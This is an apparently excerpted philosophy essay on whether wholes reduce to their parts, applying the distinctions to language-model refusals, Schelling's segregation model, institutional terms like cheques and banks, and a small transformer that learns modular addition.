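# Do an AI system's parts explain its behaviour? Ontological, meaning and explanatory reducibility

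## Three different questions about wholes and parts

A large language model is a program that continues text. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which change during training and stay fixed afterwards. When the program runs, it uses the weights and the input to compute more numbers, called activations. Developers train most such models to refuse certain requests. If someone asks a model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, an observer might explain, "It refused because the request was dangerous."

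The observer's sentence doesn't mention weights or activations, though they produced the reply. This raises three questions. Is there anything in the model beyond its weights and activations? Can the sentence be translated into statements about them? Would such a translation, if someone had one, explain the refusal better than the sentence does? Each question needs its own argument, but people who think the model contains nothing further often take the other two as settled. They reason that if the model is only numbers, the sentence must be shorthand for a statement about numbers, and that statement must be the real explanation.

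Ontological reducibility is the claim that the whole consists only of its parts and their relations, so that fixing these fixes everything about the whole. Meaning reducibility is the claim that statements about the whole translate, without loss, into statements that use only the vocabulary for the parts. Explanatory autonomy is the claim that a description of the whole explains some behaviour adequately without the details of the parts, and that adding those details does not improve the explanation.

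Philosophers have used the word "reduction" in discussing all three questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* cites J. J. C. Smart's 1959 formula that x reduces to y only if x does not exist "over and above" y. It also cites Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap's view, from the 1930s, that reduction is a kind of translation, and Ernest Nagel's remark that whoever finds the detailed physiological conditions for headaches will have explained headaches. Philosophers of social science did much of the work of distinguishing these ideas when they argued over whether facts about societies reduce to facts about individual people.

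### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer has two kinds of parts, which read the vector at every position in the text and add something to it.

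Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a vector called the query and compares it with another vector, the key, at that position and every earlier one. It turns these comparisons into proportions that sum to one. The head then uses the proportions to mix a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a version of the mixture at the query's position. This lets the vector for the word "it" pick up information about the noun that "it" refers to.

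Neurons work on one position at a time. A neuron multiplies each number in that position's vector, x, by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant, b, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function: a = f(w·x + b). After the last layer, the program turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process, which is how it produces a refusal one token at a time.

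Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and interactions that produce it. A component, here, is any part to which such an explanation refers. It may be as small as a single weight or neuron, or as large as an attention head. Some components, such as features and circuits, are ones that researchers have to look for. A feature is a pattern of activation, often a direction in the space of possible activation vectors, that researchers treat as representing something, such as a language or a poisonous chemical. A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out an identifiable computation. Model-level behaviour is what the whole system does, such as adding numbers, refusing or lying, described without reference to its internals.

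### What the parts fix

The dependence of wholes on parts is usually stated as supervenience, which means that the whole cannot differ unless the parts differ. *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* (Robertson, 2021) recounts the philosopher Barry Loewer's image of this. Once God has fixed the facts of fundamental physics, he has no further choice to make about whether oranges are square or how economies run. A language model fits the image well, because two runs can produce different text only if they differ in their weights, input, arithmetic or random draws.

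Supervenience is weaker than ontological reducibility, which entails it. If a law of nature attached a ghost to every brain, and always the same ghost to the same brain state, the ghosts would supervene on brains without consisting of brain tissue. A supervenience claim must also specify which parts belong to the base. Whether a request is dangerous depends on chemistry and on who sends it, and even a complete description of the activations would not settle it. So the refusal may supervene on the network, its input and its draws, while the observer's whole sentence, including "because the request was dangerous", supervenes only on these together with some of their surroundings.

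A property is emergent when a whole has it but its parts do not. In weak emergence, the parts determine the new property. In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers that its parts do not determine, so strong emergentists reject ontological reducibility. In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Max Planck Law, 2024), Daria Kim applies this distinction to neural networks. A single artificial neuron cannot make the predictions that a trained network makes, and Kim classes the network's predictive capacity as weakly emergent. This seems right, because every activation follows by arithmetic from the numbers before it, which leaves no room for a further causal power.

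Kim also holds that the capacity fits explanatory reductionism, the view that interactions among the components fully explain what the system does, because the components and the rules of their interaction determine the capacity. But this shows only that the capacity is ontologically reducible. In Robertson's example of a kettle, the motions of the water molecules determine that the water boils, but for someone who knows that the water has reached 100°C under ordinary conditions, a list of those motions adds nothing to the explanation of the boiling. Weak emergence is compatible with both explanatory reductionism and its denial.

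### Bridge laws and multiple realisation

Nagel gave the most influential account of what it takes for one theory to reduce to another. On his account the laws of the reduced theory must follow logically from those of the reducing theory. Where the two theories use different words, the derivation needs extra premises to connect them, and these are the bridge laws. The common reading gives a bridge law the form of a biconditional:

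∀x (Fx ↔ Px)

Here F is a term in the higher-level theory, and P is a condition stated in the vocabulary of the lower-level theory. A bridge law for refusal would be that a run of the model is a refusal if and only if its activations satisfy P.

The form leaves open what sort of connection the law expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Nagel allowed it to be a link of meaning, a convention adopted by scientists, or an empirical fact. Only a link of meaning gives a translation in the ordinary sense. People read thermometers competently long before anyone connected temperature with molecular motion, so that connection was a discovery about heat rather than about what people had meant by "hot". A reduction of Nagel's kind can therefore succeed where meaning reducibility, which is the more demanding claim, fails.

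Jerry Fodor (1974) attacked even the less demanding one. He challenged the inference that, because the subject matter of psychology is part of the subject matter of physics, psychological theories must reduce to physical theories. His argument rests on multiple realisation, the fact that different arrangements of parts can produce the same higher-level state or behaviour. In *Linguistics as a “special science”*, Elffers (2019) quotes his example of a monetary exchange, which may involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. These have nothing physically interesting in common. The condition P in the bridge law would therefore have to be a list, "P₁ or P₂ or P₃" and so on, and Fodor did not accept that such a list picks out a kind of thing that physics has laws about.

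The argument has a well-known weakness, because a derivation that runs through a long list of alternatives is still a derivation. Sober (1999) criticised the argument at length in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, and Robertson sums up his complaint by asking why a smattering of the word "or" should prevent reduction. Beth's theorem, a result in logic, is also a problem for anyone who wants supervenience without definitions. For theories in first-order logic, if the lower-level vocabulary fixes the application of a higher-level word in every model of the theory, then the theory yields an explicit definition of that word in the lower-level vocabulary.

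A computer stores each of a neural network's activations with finite precision, so the network has a finite number of possible states for inputs up to a given length. There is therefore a complete list of the states that lead to a given string of words, even if no one could write it down. Multiple realisation cannot show that no such list exists. But meaning reducibility requires the list to mean the same as "it refused", and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. After retraining, the list would no longer apply to the model, but the word "refused" would apply just as before. A list with the same meaning would have to cover every network that could refuse anything, including networks that nobody has built.

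Interpretability researchers would offer a shorter translation, such as "the feature for dangerous chemicals was active". This is useful to know, but it isn't a strict translation, because the feature's label uses the vocabulary of chemicals and danger that the translation was supposed to avoid. A strict translation would have to describe the feature only in numbers, as a direction in activation space.

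### A test for explanatory autonomy

People's intuitions differ about whether a description of the whole explains enough. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, offers a more exact criterion and illustrates it with a pigeon that pecks at red targets. The shade of the target matters in that the pigeon will peck at a scarlet target but not a turquoise one. But once the target is red, the exact shade of red makes no further difference to whether the pigeon pecks. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. "The target was scarlet" is more detailed than "the target was red", but it is a worse explanation because it suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson target.

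Robertson states the idea as a relation between probabilities. Let M be the higher-level state, let m₁, m₂ and so on be the lower-level states that can realise it, and let O be the outcome to explain. The description in terms of M is autonomous with respect to O if

P(O | M and mᵢ) = P(O | M), for every mᵢ that realises M.

The equation means that if the higher-level state is held fixed, changing which lower-level state realises it does not change the probability of the outcome. Robertson adds that the lower-level state must matter before one takes M into account, so that P(O | mᵢ) is greater than P(O). Without this requirement, the condition would be too easy to meet. For example, the position of a football left at home is irrelevant to the flight of one in the park, but this is not an interesting case of autonomy. Any system in state mᵢ is also in state M, since mᵢ realises M, so the left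 side of the equation is just P(O | mᵢ). The test is therefore whether the outcome has the same probability under every realiser.

An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. Let M be the state in which a model has classified a request as dangerous. Suppose three patterns of activation realise M: m₁ occurs when the request names a known poison, m₂ when the user announces a plan to hurt someone, and m₃ when the danger is clear only from earlier parts of the conversation. The outcome O is that the model refuses. A more detailed outcome, O*, is that the model refuses and names a chemical in its reply.

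| State | Share of cases of M | Probability of O (refuses) | Probability of O* (refuses and names a chemical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| m₂ | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| m₃ | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| M overall | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

Suppose also that a tenth of all requests put the model into state M, and that it mistakenly refuses 5 per cent of the rest. The overall rate of refusal is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. Someone who learns only that the activations are in pattern m₁ should raise the probability of refusal from 0.14 to 0.95, so the activations matter. But someone who already knows that the model is in M should already assign 0.95, and learning which pattern realised M does not change that. The test succeeds for the outcome "refuses", and "it classified the request as dangerous" is an adequate explanation without further detail.

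It fails for O*. The probability of O* given M alone is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.44, but given the particular pattern it is 0.80, 0.10 or 0.05. Explaining why the reply named a chemical therefore requires either going below M or finding a better higher-level state, such as "classified the request as dangerous because of a named poison". The model and its activations are the same in both calculations, and only the thing to be explained has changed. Robertson makes the same observation about a rock that breaks a window. Given that the rock weighed over 5 kg, its exact mass is irrelevant to whether the window broke, though it may be relevant to exactly how the window broke.

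So autonomy is relative to an outcome, as Woodward also insists, and there is no general answer to whether a model's behaviour is autonomous of its parts. The example also illustrates his point that multiple realisation is not enough for autonomy. Three patterns realise M in both columns, but the test also requires that the differences between them not affect the outcome.

Real cases will seldom give exact equality. Suppose a fourth pattern, m₄, occurs when the user writes in a cipher, and that it accounts for 1 per cent of the cases of M and the model refuses in only 30 per cent of these. The probability of refusal given M becomes 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.9435, so the equation holds approximately for the common patterns and badly for the rare one. Robertson's remedy is to state background conditions that exclude the exception, here "provided that the request is in plain language". This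 is harmless if the purpose is to explain why the model refuses ordinary users, but it leaves out m₄, which is nearly all that someone studying attacks on the model will care about.

The test has two requirements. Woodward defines relevance by what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable, since a correlation between an activation pattern and an outcome may have a third cause. Such interventions are easier in neural networks than in brains or economies, because researchers can overwrite activations and observe the result. Woodward also holds that variables must be distinct if one is to cause the other. If M were just the state of being about to refuse, the equation would hold trivially and explain nothing. Researchers therefore need evidence other than the refusal itself that the model has classified a request as dangerous.

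If M passes the test, Woodward claims only that the explanation by M is no worse than the one by m₁, supposing that someone could produce the latter. Some defenders of higher-level explanation would like the stronger conclusion that the explanation by M is better.

### How the claims combine

Each claim can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. Six of them have recognisable holders.

| Ontological reducibility | Meaning reducibility | Explanatory autonomy | Who would hold it |
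|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A materialist who follows Carnap on translation and thinks that the parts always explain better |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone who explains the broken window by saying that the rock weighed over 5 kg |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fodor, on psychology and economics |
| Yes | No | No | Paul and Patricia Churchland, on everyday psychology |
| No | No | Yes | A strong emergentist who thinks that the new powers suffice to explain the behaviour |
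| No | No | No | A mind–body dualist who explains actions by mind and nerves together |

The rock example shows that translation does not rule out autonomy. "The rock weighed over 5 kg" translates into the statement that the masses of its grains add up to more than 5 kg, yet how that mass is distributed among ordinary grains is irrelevant to whether the window breaks. Robertson therefore treats autonomy and reduction as separate matters. Fodor, by contrast, tied the autonomy of a science to its irreducibility, and so had to worry that some future reduction would destroy it. The Churchlands argue that neuroscience will replace much of our talk of beliefs and desires. They accept that people consist of physical parts, but they do not expect the old vocabulary to translate into the new, and they think the old explanations are inferior. Kim accepts ontological reducibility for neural networks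 and denies autonomy, and her argument does not depend on whether the words translate.

The table omits the two combinations in which translation succeeds but ontological reducibility fails. They sound contradictory, and are possible only because a vocabulary may be unable to describe everything. Suppose people only ever talk about the words a model prints. Each of their statements translates into one about output probabilities and random draws. Someone could accept all these translations and still believe that the model has experiences that no arrangement of weights could determine, because the vocabulary has no word for experience. This person could then accept or deny autonomy, depending on the outcome in question. If the vocabulary could express every fact about the whole, both combinations would be impossible, because a complete translation implies supervenience.

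### The other meaning of "emergent"

In writing about language models, "emergent" usually describes an ability that large models have and small models lack. A standard example is three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion weights scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. This usage concerns differences between models, whereas weak and strong emergence concern the relation between a single model and its components.

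Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that "emergence" should keep its part-whole sense. They ask for a small number of higher-level variables that explain or predict the system's behaviour and screen off details such as weights and activations, which is very nearly the condition in Robertson's equation. Fluid dynamics meets this condition for water because it predicts flow from a few bulk quantities without tracking individual molecules. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a description to exist. A program missing its last control loop works as soon as a programmer adds it, but that is only a jump in performance. Conversely, researchers trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found an internal representation of the board, with no increase in scale involved. This case is uncertain,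 however, because a later study claimed that the supposed model of the board was a large bag of heuristics. Krakauer and colleagues also think that claims of emergence need stronger evidence in trained systems than in crystals or gases. Training adjusts every weight individually on data that is already rich in structure, so an impressive ability may simply be what training put there, and finding out requires looking inside the network.

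Jason Wei and colleagues gave the standard definition of emergence with scale in 2022 and catalogued 137 such abilities, which they said nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the scoring. Accuracy gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, and under a measure that does, the arithmetic of the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey that follows the argument into 2026, find the reply overstated. The smoother measure treats 2724 as a near miss for 9724, though it is wrong by 7,000. Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models, while Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions in the learning of facts even with a continuous measure. Zhao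 and colleagues (2026) may have explained the conflict. They trained many copies of the same small models from different random starting points and found that, near the critical size, the copies split into one group that succeeded and another that failed. A single series of models can therefore show a jump even though the chance of success rises gradually with size. Krakauer and colleagues hold that, whichever account is right, a curve of accuracy against size cannot show whether some simpler description of the network screens off its weights.

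## Segregated neighbourhoods, bank cheques and interest rates

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that "all phenomena of society are phenomena of human nature", and he expected any laws of society to follow from the laws of individual thought, feeling and action. About sixty years later the French sociologist Émile Durkheim took the opposite view. He wrote that a living cell contains only mineral particles, yet life cannot reside in its atoms of hydrogen or carbon. He argued that social facts likewise reside in the society and not in its members. The philosopher Daniel Little contrasts the two passages in his essay *Generativity and emergence*.

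The two men disagreed about less than this suggests. In the same passage Durkheim grants that society "contains nothing but individuals". He denies that the new facts reduce to facts about those individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* also quotes his rule that the cause of a social fact lies in earlier social facts rather than in states of individual minds. But the comparison with the cell does not support either claim. Although no single atom in a cell is alive, the atoms and their relations together may still determine everything about the cell, and the same may be true of a segregated city and its residents.

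Mill's successors hold that social science should explain social phenomena by facts about individuals, a view they call methodological individualism. In 1991 Little divided it into three theses, about what society consists of, what social words mean and how social facts should be explained. These correspond closely to the three claims distinguished above. According to *Methodological Individualism and Methodological Localism*, by Little, Bulle and Di Iorio, he considered the first, ontological thesis trivially true and the other two mistaken.

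### Segregation on a line

The economist Thomas Schelling showed how individuals can produce a social pattern that none of them wants. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he arranged 35 stars and 35 zeros in a line at random, with each symbol representing a resident of one of two types. A resident's neighbours are the four nearest residents on each side, or fewer near the ends of the line. Everyone wants at least half of their neighbours to be of their own type.

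At the start, 26 residents are discontented. They take turns from left to right. Each moves to the nearest point between two others where half its neighbours will be of its own type, unless its neighbourhood has become acceptable in the meantime. The star in second place moves first. Only one of its five neighbours is a star. It passes six residents and stops between the eighth and the ninth, where two of the four residents on each side are stars.

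These moves upset some residents who had been content, and after the first round eight of them want to move. After a second round everyone is content. The line before and after, with an x for each star and an o for each zero, is:

```
oxoooxxoxooxxooxxxoxxoxxooxxooxxooxxoxoxooxxxoxxoooooxxxoooxooxxoxoxxo
ooooooooxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxooooooooooxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxooooooooooooooooxxxxxx
```

There are now six clusters, with 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 members. That makes 36 stars and 34 zeros, so Schelling seems to have miscopied one symbol, but this does not affect the pattern. To measure the segregation, he counted every resident's neighbours. The total is 540, since residents near the ends have fewer than eight, and 440 of these neighbours, or 81.5 per cent, are of the same type as the resident. The other 100 come from the five borders between clusters. At each border, ten pairs of unlike residents live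 within four places of each other, and each pair is counted twice, once for each resident.

Every resident wanted at least half of their neighbours to be of their own type. A line that alternated between stars and zeros, singly or in pairs, would have given everyone exactly half. Instead, 30 of the 70 residents end up with no neighbours of the other type, including any who would have liked some. Yet the starting line, the rule and the order of moves determine where every cluster falls. Durkheim was right that the segregation is not in any one resident, but the residents and their positions are enough to produce it.

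Schelling also tried a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with 138 counters and the rest of the squares empty. A counter's neighbours were those on the eight surrounding squares, and discontented counters moved to the nearest acceptable empty square. In the random starting position, 53 per cent of the zeros' neighbours were zeros and 46 per cent of the stars' neighbours were stars. When Schelling worked from the centre outwards, the figures rose to about five-sixths and four-fifths. When he started from the upper left corner, the segregation was more extreme, and two-thirds of the counters had no neighbours of the other type. In the terms of Robertson's test, the order of moves is highly relevant to the particular map but close to irrelevant to whether the board becomes segregated.

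The strength of the preference mattered more. Like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1 when each counter needed about a third of its neighbours to be of its own type, and by more than 4 to 1 when it needed half. Schelling then tried a different motive, in which each counter needed three neighbours of its own type, regardless of how many were of the other type. Just over 75 per cent of neighbours were again of the same type. An observer who saw only the finished board could not tell whether its residents had been avoiding a minority position or looking for company, so different individual motives can realise the same pattern.

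Schelling's model explains little about how real cities became segregated. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of people by income, and accepted that his own mechanism might rank third behind them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who admires the model, writes in *The Schelling Model* (2012) that it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation in America. This limits the model as an explanation of American cities but doesn't affect the ontological claim, because laws and discriminatory lenders also depend on what people do. Social facts depend on objects as well. If a fire destroys a firm's only warehouse at night, the firm may be insolvent before anyone has done or thought anything different. The parts that fix social facts therefore have to include some material things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in passing.

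### Unpredictable societies

Schelling's residents follow one simple rule, but real societies might still be strongly emergent, meaning that they have powers their members do not determine. Some theorists have taken the unpredictability of social life as a sign of strong emergence. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, concludes that their arguments fail.

The philosopher Mark Bedau pointed out that even for systems like Schelling's board, there may be no formula that gives the final pattern, so that the only way to find it is to go through the moves. He doubted that this counts as prediction. Lohse replies that a computer can go through the moves before the residents do, and that scientists usually use "predicting" to mean forecasting something before it happens. Each step can also be inspected, so there is no point at which a new power could have entered. He classes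 such patterns as weakly emergent, though he admits that the argument is not conclusive.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann concluded that organisations are unpredictable in principle. How a company reacts to a tax reform, for example, depends on its internal structure, which earlier decisions have built up over years, and on the minds of its staff, which nobody can observe. Lohse answers that social scientists can make rough forecasts without reading minds, by conducting interviews and surveys, studying documents and looking for patterns that recur across organisations. He concedes that someone might demand more precision. But greater precision wouldn't settle the ontological question, because the members of an organisation may determine what it does even if nobody can find out enough about them to predict it.

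Another argument appeals to chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially. For example, in November 1989 an East German party spokesman improvised an answer at a press conference, and the Berlin Wall opened. Lohse objects that a striking story is not evidence of chaos in the mathematical sense. Such evidence would require a model of the system that shows this sensitivity, and accurate data over a long period. Researchers dispute whether even stock markets are chaotic. If the question is whether individuals fix social facts, a simpler objection is that in deterministic chaos the starting state, by definition, fixes everything that follows. Lohse mentions this objection but sets it aside because he is asking what human beings can predict, and they could never measure the starting state exactly.

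C. D. Broad's argument from the 1920s is the only one of these that would threaten ontological reducibility. Broad thought that nobody could deduce the properties of water, even from complete knowledge of hydrogen and oxygen, alone and in other compounds. The link between the elements and the compound would be an additional law of nature, which chemists could discover only by examining the compound. There might be similar laws for societies, in which case the members, their relations and the laws of individual behaviour would not together determine what the society does. Within a few years, however, quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonds, and Broad's best example lost much of its force. Lohse argues that nobody could make a good case for such a social law yet, because social scientists know much less about individuals than chemists in the 1920s knew about atoms. He doesn't claim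 to have shown that such laws are impossible.

### Cashing a cheque

In 1955 the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum argued that even if individuals and their surroundings fix the social facts, not every statement about a society can be restated as a long statement about individuals. His example was a customer who withdraws money from a bank. *Methodological individualism reconsidered* (Lukes, 1968) retells it from the point of view of a Martian, who sees one man pass a piece of paper through iron bars and another man mark it. The Martian has seen every movement but does not understand what happened until someone explains that a bank teller was certifying a withdrawal slip.

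The same difficulty arises in translating "Anna cashed a cheque at the bank" without using words for institutions. "Anna handed a man a piece of paper and he handed her some others" would also be true if they were swapping stamps. The translator might add what the two of them believed. But they believed that the first piece of paper was a cheque and that the others were money, so the translator needs institutional words to describe their beliefs. The beliefs wouldn't be enough either. If a swindler had set up a false counter and hired an innocent man to staff it, Anna and the man might move and think exactly as they would in a real bank, but Anna would not have cashed a cheque at one. To exclude this case, the translator has to mention who hired the man and with what authority, which brings in employers, owners and the law.

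An individualist might define money as whatever people accept in exchange because they expect others to accept it in turn. This definition refers only to people and their expectations, and there may be similar ones for cheques and banks. But each definition must avoid the other institutional words, and the one for "bank" must cover both village savings clubs and firms with a million customers. Even successful definitions would probably be more like a theory of banking than a statement of what Anna's friends mean when they say where she has been. The cheque example therefore gives good reason to doubt strict translation, though no one has shown that such definitions are impossible.

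Lukes adds that the phrase "facts about individuals" is itself unclear. He arranges the things one can say about a person on a scale:

| What one says of a person | What it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Genetic make-up, brain states | Nothing about consciousness or society |
| Aggression, gratification | Consciousness |
| Co-operation, power, esteem | A social context, but no particular institution |
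| Cashing cheques, saluting, voting | Particular kinds of institution |

If individualists allow only the first three rows, they rule out most of the explanations that people give in everyday life and that historians and sociologists give. If they also allow the fourth, the restriction achieves very little, because its descriptions of individuals also involve institutions. Lukes asks why anyone should then be free to mention the bank teller but not the bank. He makes the same point about armies. Statements about an army are true only because other statements about soldiers are true, but the two kinds of statement differ in meaning, and a person can be a soldier only if there is an army.

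Some social words can be defined by describing individual residents. A cluster in Schelling's line is an unbroken run of residents of one type, and the rate of segregation is a count of neighbours. But Schelling had to move the symbols to find out that clusters of about twelve form when residents demand that at least half their neighbours be of their own type, because the definitions do not show this.

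Brodbeck (1958), in *Methodological Individualisms*, had already separated these two issues. Whether we can define group terms using terms for individuals is a question of meaning. Whether the laws about groups follow from laws about individuals is a question of reduction, and it depends on what she called composition rules, which state how things behave when combined. Knowing how people behave alone or in pairs is not enough to predict how they will behave in a crowd. Brodbeck was more optimistic than Mandelbaum about definitions, and held that group terms are dispensable in a way that psychological terms are not, since only empirical laws connect psychology with physiology. She also denied that an autonomous science of groups would commit anyone to holism. So one can accept meaning reducibility, as she did, and still leave open whether sociology has laws of its own.

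Most individualists today do not defend the claim that statements about society can be translated into statements about people. Bulle and Di Iorio tell Little that no methodological individualist forbids words for social properties, and that all the empirical explanations individualists have offered use such words. Little agrees that social scientists who call themselves individualists are making a claim about how to explain, not about which words to use. If so, the cheque example refutes a thesis that few of them hold. It still shows that "talk of society is shorthand for talk of people" does not follow from "society consists only of people", and individualists have to defend their claim about explanation separately.

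### Interest rates and individual borrowers

The British philosopher John Watkins defended methodological individualism with an example about inflation. He called an explanation of inflation by full employment only "half-way". A "rock-bottom" explanation would deduce the inflation from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and inter-relations of individuals. In the 1980s the social theorist Jon Elster gave a practical reason for seeking such explanations. Two large-scale events far apart in time may be correlated because of some third factor, and tracing the steps between them through individual actions is a way to check whether one caused the other. Social scientists call these steps the microfoundations of a social explanation.

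Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies, put the demand in a motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Growing a pattern means writing rules for individual agents, letting them interact and seeing whether the pattern appears, as it did on Schelling's line. This is not enough to explain the pattern, because Schelling grew very similar boards from different motives, and those motives cannot all explain the same city. *Generativity and emergence* argues that growing a pattern is not necessary either. Such models leave out much that seems to matter in real politics, such as the quality of leadership and the content of political messages, and they represent organisations poorly.

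The demand would require a story about individuals behind the familiar claim that inflation fell because the central bank raised interest rates. That story might include a family that cancelled a holiday when its mortgage payments went up, a builder who postponed a project and a shopkeeper who had fewer customers and left his prices unchanged. If the family had gone on holiday and put off buying a car instead, inflation would still have fallen. It would not have fallen if the bank had not raised rates. The rise in rates, rather than the exact set of choices through which it worked, made the difference.

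Christian List and Kai Spiekermann argued in 2013 for a general principle of this sort. They accept that individual attitudes and behaviour underlie all political phenomena. But some social regularities are robust, meaning they would still hold if different individual behaviour realised the same social conditions. They say these regularities should be explained at the social level, because describing what particular individuals did leaves out what made the difference. This conclusion is stronger than Woodward's, which is only that the higher-level explanation is no worse. For regularities that are not robust, List and Spiekermann recommend individualist explanations.

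Critics reply with what philosophers call the exclusion argument. The choices of borrowers and shopkeepers were already enough to bring inflation down, so the interest rate was not a further cause. List and Spiekermann can answer that being enough to bring about an effect is different from making the difference to it. I think individualists would give List and Spiekermann more trouble by replying that the story about the family and the builder was needlessly specific.

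Watkins allowed the individuals in a rock-bottom explanation to be anonymous and have only typical dispositions. "Borrowing became more expensive, so enough people spent less" is such an explanation, and it holds as well as the interest-rate explanation does when the holiday in the example is changed to a car. Robustness is therefore a reason to avoid detailed biographies, but not clearly a reason to reject individualism.

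It is also hard to know how robust a regularity is. In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could keep unemployment lower by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions in the past. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that such relations may break down when a government tries to exploit them. Once people expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears. The old figures came from a period when expectations were fairly stable, so economists could not tell from them how much the relation depended on that stability. The link between interest rates and inflation also depends on what people expect, so anyone who claims that it is autonomous has to state the range of conditions over which it holds.

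The psychologist and social theorist Keith Sawyer reached a similar position, which he calls non-reductive individualism, by applying Fodor's argument about multiple realisation to societies. He accepts that societies consist only of individuals, but argues that the members of a church or a political movement can be arranged in so many ways that no single condition on individuals corresponds to being a church. He concludes that social properties can have effects that individual-level laws do not capture. His argument has the same weakness as Fodor's, because a long list of arrangements may still support a derivation. It also establishes autonomy only if churches with different arrangements behave alike.

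### What a researcher owes

In a 1986 book, Little accepted the demand for microfoundations, requiring anyone who made a claim about a social structure's causal powers to give some account of how individual actions produced them. Little and colleagues report that he later found this requirement too strict, because many convincing historical and sociological explanations do not meet it. He now asks only that the researcher be confident that microfoundations exist. He says an engineer can explain a bridge's collapse by the properties of its steel without deriving those properties from fundamental physics.

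Little calls this position the relative explanatory autonomy of the social. One of his examples is a system of tax collection that makes local officials prone to corruption. If studies find that the system has this effect in many cultures, a researcher may cite it as the cause of a further effect, such as a shortage of public money, without describing the officials' motives. Little expects to find such stable properties more often in organisations and institutions than in whole societies, where regularities are scarce.

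As Little acknowledges, the weaker requirement amounts to ontological individualism, the thesis that social facts depend on the actions and thoughts of individuals. Everyone in the dispute can meet it for every claim, including the false ones, so it doesn't help anyone decide which social explanations to believe. In the tax example, it is the evidence from different cultures that helps us decide. Without such evidence, Elster's worry about a third cause remains, and studying how the officials actually behave may be the best way to answer it.

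There is now little dispute about the ontological question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that very few people still believe in nations or societies with powers that override those of their members, and most holists accept that individuals, sometimes together with material objects, determine the social facts. Holists and individualists disagree about whether explanations in social terms are indispensable and whether they need microfoundations.

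Part of this disagreement comes from the unclear boundary that Lukes noticed. Many individualists count a social role as a property of the person who has it, while many holists count it as a social phenomenon, because nobody could have the role without the institution. Both sides then accept the explanation "Anna got her money because the teller accepted her cheque", but one classes it as individualist and the other as holist.

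## A small network that adds numbers on a clock

Schelling knew what rule his residents followed because he made it up. Nobody writes the rules that a trained neural network follows, so researchers have to work them out from its weights. They have come closest with very small networks trained on arithmetic, so these are the most favourable cases for explaining a network by its parts.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it keeps the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 110 + 8 gives 5. The transformer has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input is two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign. Each number is a separate token with its own vector, and the vectors start out random, so at first nothing in the network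 marks 7 as a neighbour of 8. The network computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers and gives the one with the highest score.

The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error that falls as the network gives the right answers more probability. The researchers also used weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight, so that only weights that help to reduce the loss stay large.

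The network soon got all its training sums right but still did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as if it had memorised the answers. Thousands more passes through the training data seemed to change little. Then, after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of jump in 2022 and called it grokking. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that researchers soon found grokking in other kinds of network, though some had suspected that the transformer design was responsible.

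### Addition as rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered works like adding hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the hour hand passes 12 and starts again. The network adds numbers in the same way, using several clocks with 113 marks each.

First, the network converts each number to a position on a circle. The vector for a number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, adding 1 to a moves the clock hand one mark, and with k = 14 it moves the hand fourteen marks.

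The attention heads and neurons then combine the two positions by identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Last, the network computes a score for every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the highest score goes to the c that equals a + b modulo 113.

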